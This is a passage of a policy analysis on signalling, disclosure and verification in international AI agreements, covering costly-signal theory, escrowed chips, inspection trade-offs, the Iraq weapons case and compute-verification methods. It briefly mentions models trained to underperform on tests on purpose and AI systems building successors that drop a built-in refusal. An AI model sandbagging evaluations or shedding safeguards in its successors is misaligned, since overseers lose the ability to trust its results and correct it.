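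A weak leader may bluff about capability by posing as strong, while an aggressive leader, possibly a very strong one, may bluff about intention by posing as restrained. An action that supports a claim about capability can damage a claim about intention. For example, if a leader unveils a model that is excellent at breaking into foreign computers, the follower learns that the leader is strong but also has more reason to fear the leader. A negotiator should therefore decide which belief to change before choosing a signal. Sometimes a leader can show capability more simply by letting the follower test the model.

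### Four ways to pay for a signal

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two kinds of costly signal. A state can sink costs by doing something expensive straight away, such as mobilising troops. Or it can tie its hands by creating audience costs, the losses a leader suffers for failing to follow through on a public threat or promise. Fearon had voters and other domestic audiences in mind, but later work also includes damage to a country's reputation abroad.

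Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noted that these signals differ in when the state incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on its later actions. Quek named the other two possible combinations instalment costs and reducible costs.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does keeping its word change the cost? | AI example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk | Now | No | Building a large centre for testing AI systems |
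| Instalment | Later | No | Accounting for the chips in data centres, year after year |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Publicly promising to test and evaluate models |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost if it keeps its word | Handing chips to a neutral country that returns them later |

All but the last of these examples come from *Decoding Intentions* (2023), in which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied the four categories to AI.

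Quek's examples are mostly military. When the United States builds a nuclear base to show that it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an instalment cost. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost, because a government pays for them now but would lose fewer people in a war, which makes its threat to fight more believable. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo Bay. Just before Khrushchev proposed a settlement, he received a Soviet intelligence report that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties. In these cases the state recovers its costs by fighting, so a state that wanted to signal restraint would instead need costs that it could recover by keeping the peace.

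Real signals usually combine several kinds of cost. Suppose a leader announces that it will respect a trigger and ships some of its chips to a neutral country as security. Transport is a sunk cost, the yearly rent is an instalment cost, the chips themselves are a reducible cost, and the announcement ties the leader's hands. Combining costs can change whether leaders bluff. They never do in Fearon's models, which treat sunk costs and tied hands separately. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) modelled mobilisation as both, because it costs money and improves the chance of winning a war. He found that bluffing was then possible.

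### Why burning money fails

In the two-type example, the follower makes the only offer. A strong leader accepts 0.7 or more and a weak leader accepts 0.5 or more. Suppose the follower offers 0.7 to any leader that first burns money worth 0.05 of the stake. Either type would end up with 0.65 after burning the money. A weak leader would burn it, because it would otherwise get 0.5. A strong leader can get 0.7 by racing, so only bluffers would send this signal.

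Burning more resources to signal strength wouldn't help. The weak leader gains 0.2 from being believed, so it would burn any amount up to that. The strong leader gains nothing from being believed, because the follower would offer it only what it could get by racing anyway.

The signal therefore has to cost a weak leader more than a strong one. Call the two costs w and s, and let X be the share that the follower offers to a leader that sends the signal. The strong leader will send it only if X − s is at least 0.7, and the weak leader will refrain only if X − w is no more than 0.5. Both conditions can hold only if

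w − s ≥ 0.2.

The research duty in the earlier menu, which cost a weak leader 0.2 more than a strong one, just met this condition.

It is hard to think of an AI signal that would hurt a bluffer much more than an honest company. One candidate is lending most of a company's human researchers to public institutes for a year. A company whose AI systems did 90 percent of the research could do this and lose relatively little, while a company that still depended on those people would fall behind. But nobody knows whether the difference would amount to a fifth of the stake, and a rival might suspect that the company had kept its best people.

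Signals also have a weakness that menus do not. Once a strong leader has lent out its researchers, it will accept 0.7, so the follower has no reason to give it the higher share that made the signal worth sending. A leader that foresees this will keep its researchers. To prevent this, the follower would have to commit to the better terms beforehand, which is in effect offering a menu.

The signal works better when the leader makes the offer. The leader can then get 0.9 if the follower believes it is strong, but only 0.7 if the follower believes it is weak, so both types now gain 0.2 from being taken for strong. If sending the signal takes 0.15 from a strong leader's payoff and 0.25 from a weak leader's, only the strong leader gains by sending it, even though the difference is just 0.1. A signal that takes the same amount from both still fails to separate them, except when that amount is exactly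 0.2 and both types are indifferent to sending it.

A signal that does not deter every bluff may still lower the risk of war. In an example from Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), a challenger gains 10 if the defender gives in and 0 if it never starts the dispute. Escalating reduces a tough challenger's payoff by 5. If it reduces a weak challenger's payoff by 11, the weak challenger never bluffs, because it would end up worse off even if the defender gave in. If the reduction is only 7, bluffing can be worthwhile. But because the bluffer loses that 7 whether or not the defender resists, the defender can resist 15 percent of the time, instead of the 50 percent needed when escalating carries no penalty. The weak challenger bluffs no more often than it would without the penalty, and the risk of war falls by 70 percent.

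### A public vow changes the state that makes it

Now suppose the leader's president vows on television never to accept less than 0.7, perhaps by promising to reject any trigger below 90 percent automation. If the president later gives way, voters and allies will impose a penalty equal to 0.15 of the stake.

Before the vow, a weak leader would accept 0.5. After it, an offer of 0.6 is worth only 0.45 to the leader, less than the 0.5 it expects from racing, so it will race. It now needs at least 0.65. The vow has made the weak leader harder to bargain with without revealing whether the leader is strong, since a strong leader could have made the same vow and would never incur the penalty.

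This also changes the follower's gamble. The lowest shares that the two types will accept are now 0.65 and 0.7, so a low offer saves the follower only 0.05 if the leader accepts it. The follower will therefore gamble only if it puts the chance of a strong leader below 20 percent, whereas before the vow the threshold was 50 percent. At a chance of 40 percent, it now offers 0.7 and the two sides never race. The weak leader gains 0.2 from the vow and never has to break it.

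Vows are dangerous because the follower can make them too. If it publicly promises to keep at least 0.4, with the same penalty, no deal with a weak leader is possible. Giving the leader 0.6 would penalize the leader's president too heavily, giving it 0.7 would penalize the follower's president too heavily, and any split in between would penalize both. Without the vows, both sides would have accepted any leader's share from 0.5 to 0.7.

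Fearon's 1997 models contain the same trade-off. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but tying hands creates a greater risk of war. In the introduction to a book on the search for credibility, Reiter (2025) argues that states avoid tying their hands because they want to stay flexible. Flexibility would be even more valuable in talks about a technology that changes every few months.

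### Promising not to use a decisive lead

A follower may believe everything the leader claims about its capability and still refuse to sign, because it fears what the leader would do after winning. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine in detail how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. Such an advantage would let it get its way on everything indefinitely. They are not sure this is possible, but a rival that believed in it might start a war to prevent it.

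Their model has three steps:

1. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It chooses a signal.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to launch a preventive war. If it does, both sides bear the cost of the war and the game ends.
3. If the rival holds back, the United States gains the decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Exploiting it is worth a great deal to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained one. For the rival, it is worse than war.

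Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side loses 0.1 in a preventive war, an aggressive United States gains 0.5 by dominating the rival, and the rival loses 1 if it is dominated.

Sunk costs can't distinguish a restrained United States from an aggressive one. A restrained United States would give up as much as 0.1 for a signal that prevented the war. An aggressive one would give up as much as 0.6, because it would avoid the war and then gain 0.5 from domination. It would therefore also send any signal that a restrained United States would be willing to send. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since the United States would incur them whether or not it exploited its advantage. As with the weak leader that burned money, the bluffer gains more from being believed than the honest type does.

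A tied-hands signal can work if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain from domination, here 0.5. An aggressive United States would then make the promise and keep it. A restrained one would make the same promise, so the rival could not tell which type it faced, but the promise would still prevent war because either type would keep it.

Patell and Guest find one situation in which tied hands would also separate the types. The aggressive United States would have to be so worried about leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because the rival might catch up, that it preferred an immediate war to a binding promise. The penalty would also have to be at least the gain from domination plus the cost of the war, or 0.6 in the example. Probably few governments would rather be attacked than reassure a rival.

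A large enough penalty is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Other countries normally punish a promise-breaker by refusing to cooperate with it later, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need their cooperation. Patell and Guest expect such a state to still care somewhat about its reputation, since ruling as a tyrant is less attractive than leading a prosperous world, but they doubt this would be enough.

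### Chips in escrow

A material penalty would depend less on anyone's willingness to punish. In an escrow arrangement, the United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. This is a reducible cost. In the model, it works under the same condition as tied hands, which is that the assets are worth at least as much as domination.

If the third party returned the assets on a fixed date, an aggressive United States could wait to get them back and then attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest using something that the United States could leave in escrow indefinitely and still use. Computer chips are a good candidate, because many American chips could sit in a country that Washington has little control over while American companies used them remotely to train and run models. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word.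 Alternatively, the third party could return the assets a set time after the United States reached a certain level of AI development, which would give the rival a period of relative safety in which to negotiate or catch up. That period could begin when an AI research automation trigger is met.

The parties would also have to agree on the size of the deposit. A sum that seems huge today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. Patell and Guest mention increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. But a government would probably value its artefacts at far less than half of world leadership.

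A state strong enough to dominate its rival might be strong enough to take the assets back. The host could reduce this danger by destroying the assets as soon as it noticed an attack. The United States would then have to strike the rival and the host at the same time.

Patell and Guest also consider making domination impossible instead of expensive, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. With automated research, however, an AI system that refuses to attack other countries might still help build a successor that doesn't refuse. The promise would last only if each generation built the same refusal into the next, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that. A technique that did ensure it could also make harmful principles permanent.

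### When power or leaders change

Patell and Guest return to two problems throughout their analysis. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a signal has to remain convincing after AI has made the sender much more powerful. By then, today's penalties may look small and today's good behaviour may be a poor guide to how the sender will act. The second, the type shift problem, is that a state's type can change, although standard signalling models assume it is fixed. Elections replace leaders, and leaders who acquire great power may change their minds about how to use it.

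In the model, the rival holds back only if

chance of exploitation ≤ cost of war to the rival / cost of being dominated.

With the numbers above, the limit is 0.1 / 1, or 10 percent. Even if the rival were certain that the current American government was restrained, it would attack if it saw more than a 10 percent chance that a later government would exploit the advantage. This assumes that the penalty wouldn't restrain the later government. If the penalty exceeded what even the most aggressive successor could gain, a change of leaders wouldn't give the rival a reason to attack.

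The limit also depends heavily on how much the rival would lose in a preventive war. Against a nuclear power, it might lose 0.8 instead of 0.1, and it would then tolerate an 80 percent chance of exploitation. A fearful rival is therefore more likely to refuse to slow down than to attack. The same inequality applies roughly to a trigger agreement if we replace the loss from war with what the follower expects to lose by racing. If the follower expects to lose little, it will need a great deal of reassurance before it accepts terms that leave the leader ahead.

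Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is unsure what will happen. The rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it for domination. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then exploit it. The overall risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 15 percent. To reduce this to 10 percent, American signals need only lower the chance of exploitation from 60 to 40 percent. If the rival were certain that the United States would get the advantage, the signals would have to lower that chance to 10 percent.

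The rival might also expect an American advantage to be temporary, in which case the promise has to hold only until the rival catches up. These arguments extend the formal model, which assumes that the advantage arrives, but they seem sound and fit the position in 2026 better than the model does. They are a reason to send modest signals early, while the rival still has these doubts.

Modest signals can still backfire. Patell and Guest propose requiring fuller reports to Congress on secret weapons programmes that use AI, but they acknowledge that this might lead rivals to think new weapons were on the way. A leader that tries to look restrained may instead look strong, which frightens the follower but might also get the leader better terms.

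### Whether anyone believes costly signals

In December 2017 Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults. Each person read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from disputed territory. They also read that the threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10, on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

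| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made a threat more believable only when the cost was reducible. Low costs of the other kinds may have failed to help because a half-hearted signal suggests that the sender isn't willing to pay for a larger one. High costs helped, although the improvement for instalment costs over a free threat was too small to be statistically reliable.

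The table is a poor guide to which kind of cost works best overall. The ratings in the "no cost" column range from 3.11 to 4.45 even though X bore no cost in any of those cases, so the wording of the descriptions must have influenced people. Comparisons within a row are more reliable. Also, the experiment tested threats, whereas a state negotiating a trigger would often want to make a reassuring promise.

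People may also understand the logic of signals better as senders than as receivers. Quek (2016) ran games with real payoffs and found that senders with more resolve were more likely to pay a sunk cost, but receivers were equally likely to give in whether or not the sender had paid.

Audience costs did better in a test reported in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026). The researchers asked 1,404 American adults to imagine that a foreign leader had threatened an American military base and then done nothing. Compared with people who read about a leader who had made no threat, they were 28.6 percentage points less likely to think that the leader's own citizens would approve. The difference was about the same whether the country was a democracy or a dictatorship. If American officials think the same way, Beijing could commit itself in public about as well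 as Washington could. Real leaders may overlook an adversary's audience costs, however. Takei and colleagues cite historical evidence that Khrushchev paid little attention to the domestic pressure on Kennedy in 1962.

Promises of peace are closer to what Patell and Guest have in mind, and they cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei on such promises. In it, 1,515 American adults read that China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up. Some also learned that this broke an earlier commitment to peace. Learning this lowered their belief in the country's future commitments by 0.40 points for China and 0.16 for Japan on a four-point scale. Breaking a promise therefore damages a country's reputation, and a rival's more than an ally's. But the broken promise had no clear effect on whether people wanted to cooperate with either government. The penalty looks real but small, well below half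 of the stake.

Receivers may dismiss even a signal that a bluffer would not copy if it conflicts with what they already believe. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) found in *The Price of Peace* that people tend to embrace signals that fit their general outlook and dismiss those that don't. Kertzer also describes a large experiment in which groups judged an adversary to be more resolved than individuals did, and then changed their minds less when they received new information. Governments make most such judgements in groups, so a signal might be more effective before the other side's advisers have agreed on a view of the sender.

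None of these experiments involved AI, and most participants were ordinary Americans, not Chinese or American officials. The results support the fairly limited advice that a government should avoid gestures that are easy to make and prefer costs that it visibly recovers by keeping its word.

### Can a company signal for its country?

The most visible acts of restraint in AI have come from companies. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. In September OpenAI shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short in alignment tests, according to the Reuters story *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Both companies presumably gave up revenue. A foreign government might wonder whether these decisions are evidence of American intentions.

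CSET's 2023 paper *Decoding Intentions* contains case studies of military AI, of "democratic AI" (the effort to build human rights and privacy into the technology), and of how companies released large language models. It warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments and may have interests at odds with those of their own country. It also finds that sending a signal can hurt a government in ways it did not intend. By promoting democratic AI, the United States risked a breach with partners who did not share those values and exposed itself to charges of hypocrisy.

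Foreign observers treat American companies as part of American power. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The analysts repeatedly linked the company's abilities to those of the American state. The US government has encouraged this view by buying from the companies. In 2025 it announced awards worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for military uses of AI.

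A government can buy or demand a capability that a company has developed, but a company's decision to hold a model back doesn't bind the government or other companies. A restrained country would want Mythos Preview kept from the public, but so would an aggressive country that wanted to keep a weapon to itself. Anthropic's explanation for withholding the model also advertised how capable it was. Beijing could reasonably conclude that the United States had become stronger without learning anything about how it would use that strength.

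The GPT-6.1 decision is even less informative about national intentions, because most companies would delay a product that failed their own tests, whatever their government was planning. It does provide some evidence about danger, since OpenAI had a commercial reason to release the model and its refusal suggests that it took the test results seriously. A rival that had dismissed American warnings about unreliable AI as a bargaining tactic might take them more seriously too. But the signal is weak because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and such a short delay costs a company little.

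Both decisions have a further limitation as signals in a trigger agreement, because a company can withhold a model from customers and still use it for research. It might even have more computing power for research, because it isn't serving the model to the public. Postponing a release is therefore poor evidence that a company is slowing the automation of AI research. Postponing internal use would be much better evidence, and would set a racing company back much more.

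A government could turn a company's decision to withhold a model into a national signal by adding a penalty of its own. Washington might announce that no American agency would use the model for attacks, and place chips in escrow that it would forfeit if an agency broke the promise. Other American developers would have to accept the same restriction, or Beijing would assume that the work had simply moved to another laboratory. Beijing would also need a way to find out whether anyone had broken the promise.

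## Proving capability through tests and inspections

Checkable evidence differs from a costly signal because a bluffer can't produce it, however much it is willing to sacrifice. If only a strong leader's models can pass a test, a weak leader will fail it. The strong leader then doesn't have to waste resources to be believed, and the proof can require few of them.

But proof doesn't always benefit the side that provides it. In the two-type example, the follower gets the whole benefit of the test when it makes the only offer, just as it would if it read the leader's telegrams. The leader will then agree to the test only if it loses nothing by doing so, or if the follower has promised better terms beforehand. When the leader makes the offer, it has more reason to volunteer for the test, because proof lets it ask for 0.9 instead of the 0.78 that an uncertain follower would concede.

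### When silence gives a state away

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods may reveal it even if no law requires them to. The same argument applies to a leader in trigger talks. Suppose its research is equally likely to be 40, 60 or 80 percent automated, and it can prove its true level but can't fake a higher one. The rival offers better terms when it thinks the level is higher.

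If leaders never showed their results, the rival would expect a level of 60, so a leader at 80 does better by showing its result. The rival then expects a silent leader to be at 50, the average of 40 and 60, so a leader at 60 can raise the rival's estimate by ten points by showing its result too. Only a leader at 40 has no reason to show its result, so the rival infers that a silent leader is at 40. The rival therefore learns the leader's level in every case without forcing anyone to disclose it.

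Now suppose that proving its level exposes the leader's research methods to the rival, and that this hurts the leader as much as losing 15 points. A leader at 80 still shows its result, because it ends up with 65 instead of 60. The rival then expects a silent leader to be at 50 on average. A leader at 60 hides its result, because showing it would leave the leader with 45. The rival can no longer distinguish this leader from one at 40, so the leader at 40 gets terms ten points better than its true level would justify.

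This outcome depends partly on how the rival is used to treating leaders who stay silent. If the rival already treated every silent leader as a 40, a leader at 60 would pay for proof and end up with 45 rather than stay silent and get 40.

| Loss from proving the level | Leader at 80 | Leader at 60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 10 points | Shows | Shows |
| 10 to 20 points | Shows | Shows only if the rival treats silence as 40 |
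| 20 to 30 points | Shows only if the rival expects it to | Hides |
| Above 30 points | Hides | Hides |

Negotiators could use this by agreeing in advance to treat a missing report as the lowest level. That would get more leaders to disclose, although their methods would still leak.

The argument also weakens if the leader might have no proof to show. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it has no reliable measurement of its own automation. Leaders at 60 and 80 that have a measurement will still show it. But the rival can't tell whether a silent leader is hiding a bad result or has no result, so it estimates a silent leader's automation at 55. A leader at 40 can therefore raise the rival's estimate by 15 points by claiming to have no measurement. That claim would be believable in AI, since even METR's long look inside Anthropic produced only a wide range of estimates.

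### Why tests catch exaggeration better than concealment

A test shows only the minimum a system can do, because the leader could have submitted an older model, withheld useful tools, or trained the model to do badly on purpose. This matters mainly when the leader is close to a trigger and wants to look weak, since a leader that wants to look strong will try its best on the test.

In the example, a leader at 80 that wants to seem less automated can get the same test result as a leader at 40. A leader that really is at 40 therefore cannot prove that it can do no better. The rival learns nothing from a low score and continues to expect 60. For the same reason, deposits tied to tests deter false claims of strength but not false claims of weakness.

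Inspections have a similar limit. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival is running a secret research programme, and inspectors find nothing at any of the rival's declared data centres. If a cheating state were equally likely to use a declared or an undeclared site, and inspectors never missed anything, the government should lower its estimate to 11 percent. But a state that knows where the inspectors will go has a strong reason to cheat elsewhere. If it always does, the estimate should stay at 20 percent.

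To prove it can do no more than it claims, a state has to account for everything it might have used. Advanced chips are the obvious thing to count. Suppose intelligence agencies estimate that a country has a million of them, give or take ten percent, and inspectors have accounted for 900,000. The number of hidden chips could then be anywhere from zero to 200,000. Better monitoring of the known chips won't narrow that range, because all the uncertainty is in the estimate of the total.

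### Which secrets a state will show

How much a state loses by proving its strength depends on what the rival can do with the proof. During the 1960s the US Navy became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, but American leaders kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, recount that a spy ring eventually gave the secret away, and the United States needed years to recover some of the ability it lost. They call a capability clandestine if, unlike a tank, it may stop working once the adversary knows about it.

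Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), argue that two things determine whether a state in a long peacetime rivalry will reveal such a capability. The state is more likely to reveal it if something else could do the same job and if the adversary would probably be slow or unable to respond. They test these predictions against the history of American antisubmarine warfare and find that they hold.

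Their shorter 2017 account gives one example of a capability the United States concealed and one it revealed. According to East German intelligence, in the early 1980s the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The United States kept the programme secret because the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. In 1983, after a Soviet aircraft shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence communications to prove that Moscow was lying about the incident. It could risk exposing this source because it had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defence bureaucracy was likely to resist an expensive overhaul of its communications.

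A state can also reveal what it can do while hiding how. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked, and apparently fed them false information about the technology. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter it. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, bases a friendly criticism of Green and Long on this distinction. A navy could show that it can hit ships from a certain distance while keeping the missile's technical details secret. Holmes also recalls that Soviet warships, with their missiles and guns crowded on deck, looked more formidable than American ships that outclassed them. Unless somebody checks, appearances can therefore impress a rival more than real strength does.

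These examples suggest that AI companies will readily demonstrate their models but protect their research records. Outsiders can test a model through a remote connection without seeing how its developer built it. Revealing research records is riskier because competitors can copy a training method easily, and sometimes quickly, once they understand it. A trigger based on research automation depends on the information that companies most want to protect. To prove that AI systems do 80 percent of its research, a laboratory would have to show how it divides work among them, which experiments they choose and how much computing power they use. Anthropic's redaction of METR's most informative evidence is what we would expect from Green and Long's argument.

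Governments may reveal more in a crisis. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu identify three situations in which a state might disclose a secret military capability: as a substitute for military action, to make a dangerous standoff less risky, or to compensate for weakness on the battlefield. A government that was losing ground in trigger talks might similarly reveal a model it had planned to keep secret.

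### Inspections that reveal too much

States often fail to limit their weapons even when a limit would save both sides money, and the usual explanation is that each fears the other would cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that a state could remove that fear by allowing inspections. They argue that states refuse inspections because inspectors learn more than whether the state is complying. For example, an inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons also finds out how to attack it.

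In their model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. An agreement with inspections has to meet two requirements. Inspectors must be likely enough to detect cheating that cheating doesn't pay, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. And inspections must not teach the monitoring state so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement, which they call the security requirement. If spying alone can't do the job, an agreement is possible only when

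lowest detection rate that deters cheating ≤ highest detection rate that is safe for the inspected state.

Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the transparency requirement is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds before the next check, and τ is the chance that inspectors detect an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the agreement saves the two sides together, G is how much better off the cheater is if it succeeds than if it is caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying.

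In one hypothetical case, the follower has a fallback of 0.2 and the leader has a fallback of 0.6, so an agreement saves 0.2. A successful breakout would give the follower 0.8, a gain of 0.6, and attempting one lowers its payoff by 0.01. If an attempt has a 10 percent chance of succeeding before the next check, inspectors need only a 17 percent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 30 percent, they need a 79 percent chance. As AI speeds up research, an attempt can achieve more between inspections, so the inspections have to be more thorough.

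The security requirement compares what each side could get by abandoning the agreement. The follower could shut out the inspectors and then attempt a breakout. At a 30 percent chance of success, this is worth 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.37. Adding the leader's fallback of 0.6 gives 0.97. The total can't exceed 1, so the inspections can improve the leader's fallback by at most 0.03. If every ten percentage points of detection gave the leader information worth 0.005 of the stake, a detection rate above 60 percent would be unsafe, and no agreement could reach the 79 percent it needs. Halving the leak would make an agreement possible. (This leaves out the small effect of leaked information on how severe the punishment for cheating would be.)

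The conflict between the two requirements is worst when the banned activity is small, quick to set up or similar to civilian work, and when other secrets are kept in the same place. For this reason, Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons. AI research looks difficult on every count. The same chips can serve customers and run experiments on the same day, and inspectors must enter buildings that contain a company's most valuable secrets.

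Negotiators can sometimes reduce how much secret information inspections reveal. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would learn about stealth technology and radar. In the second round of talks, the Americans proposed inspecting just one production facility and designed a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles. Both sides understood that some violations might escape detection, but they signed the treaty in 1987.

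### Iraq, 1991–2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and admit inspectors. It would lift sanctions only if Iraq cooperated. Investigators later found that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet Iraq continued to obstruct the inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003 to remove weapons that Iraq didn't have.

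Coe and Vaynman explain this by the danger that inspections posed to Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors needed to see Saddam's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. In captured recordings of high-level meetings, officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

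Proving that he had no hidden weapons might have gotten Saddam killed, so he had reason to refuse whether or not he had any. Many American officials took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which would have been a reasonable inference if proof had carried no risk for him. The leader at 60 keeps quiet for a similar reason when disclosure exposes its methods.

A better-known explanation is that Saddam wanted the United Nations to believe that he had disarmed and Iran to believe that he might not have. The main evidence is what he told George Piro, an FBI agent who questioned him in 2004. According to Piro's notes, quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saddam’s Weapons Bluff Aimed at Iran*, Saddam believed that Iraq could not appear weak to its enemies, especially Iran. He said he worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he kept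 the inspectors out.

Later research casts doubt on this explanation. The book chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors*, which uses Iraqi records captured after the invasion, finds no new evidence for it. In those records, Iraqi leaders tried to admit only what they thought their accusers already knew, because they expected every new admission to bring more punishment. In a recorded meeting in August 1991, Saddam complained that he had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, describes the same problem. Further revelations made sanctions relief unlikely, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place.

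Recordings made at the time are better evidence of Saddam's motives than what he told an interrogator after his capture. But the accounts overlap, because Piro's notes also record Saddam's opinion that the inspectors would have shown the Iranians where to inflict the most damage. This is the security problem Coe and Vaynman describe, with a different enemy. The bluff towards Iran may have been a minor motive, or an explanation that Saddam found more dignified than fear for his own safety.

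Iraq also destroyed many of its weapons in secret, without UN supervision, so it could not later prove that they were gone. According to *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* (Battle, 2009), Saddam told the FBI that the unsupervised destruction had been a mistake. A laboratory that deleted a dangerous model or shut down an automated research project without witnesses would have the same problem. A trigger agreement should therefore require notice before a party destroys anything it may later need to account for, and it should penalize a party less for confessing early than for being found out later.

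### What outsiders could verify about AI

Most technical work on AI verification concerns computing power, because large data centres and advanced chips are easier to find than algorithms. IFP describes four methods. Meters could record a data centre's power use and similar signals to infer what kind of work is running. Secure features in the chips could confirm certain facts about how their owner uses them. An automatic check could rerun a small sample of computations to see whether they match what the owner declared. A trusted AI system could inspect confidential records, report only whether the owner had broken the agreement, and erase its memory.

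The last three resemble the missile sensor, since they would reveal the answer to a narrow question without revealing the rest. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, they would raise the detection rate without raising the leak as much. But both governments would have to trust the chips, software or AI inspector, and each would suspect anything the other had built.

None of these methods is mature. IFP thinks that, even by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. It also thinks an agreement signed today would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. It proposes a contest in which teams run real clusters under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without getting caught, or for catching others. That seems a sensible use of money, because methods that work with honest owners may fail if an owner is determined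 to cheat.

Ordinary inspections are closer to ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that visits to data centres are possible now but need many people and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which combine short-notice visits with destructive testing of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible", it says, quoting Brundage and colleagues. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) regards video tours directed by a remote auditor as relatively established, and audits of the capacity that cloud companies rent to customers as novel. Both would initially help enforce American export controls, so governments could try them before a treaty depended on them.

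Two reports from 2025 address international agreements directly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposes six layers of verification, so that if cheaters defeat one, another might still catch them. Some layers use features on the chips, some use separate equipment such as taps on network cables, and others rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. Ben Harack and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, were fairly optimistic that states could verify some agreements using existing hardware with small additions.

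Undeclared computers remain the largest gap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, but explicitly leaves the problem of secret data centres to others. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines how to enforce limits on computing power, but leaves out consumer graphics chips, ordinary processors, and legal or political objections to inspection. IFP acknowledges that technical methods work only if each side is confident the other has no large unreported data centres. It expects intelligence agencies to provide that confidence through satellite and infrared images, intercepted communications, human sources, and records of chip sales.

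| Method | What it could show | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visits and video tours | Whether chips are where the owner says they are | Changes between visits |
| Meters and network taps | What kind of work a known site is doing | Unknown sites |
| Rerunning sample computations | Whether a declared job is the one that ran | Jobs on undeclared chips |
| Satellites, sales records and spies | Large unknown sites | What the chips there are doing |
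| Interviews and whistleblowers | Projects that leave few physical traces | Projects whose staff stay silent |

Even perfect knowledge of how a country uses its chips would not reveal how automated its research is, because experiments designed by people and by AI systems can produce identical meter readings. IFP lists more informative figures, including the ratio of computing power used for AI-designed experiments to that used for human-designed ones, how often people review the work of AI systems, and how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. All of these have to come from the company's own records.

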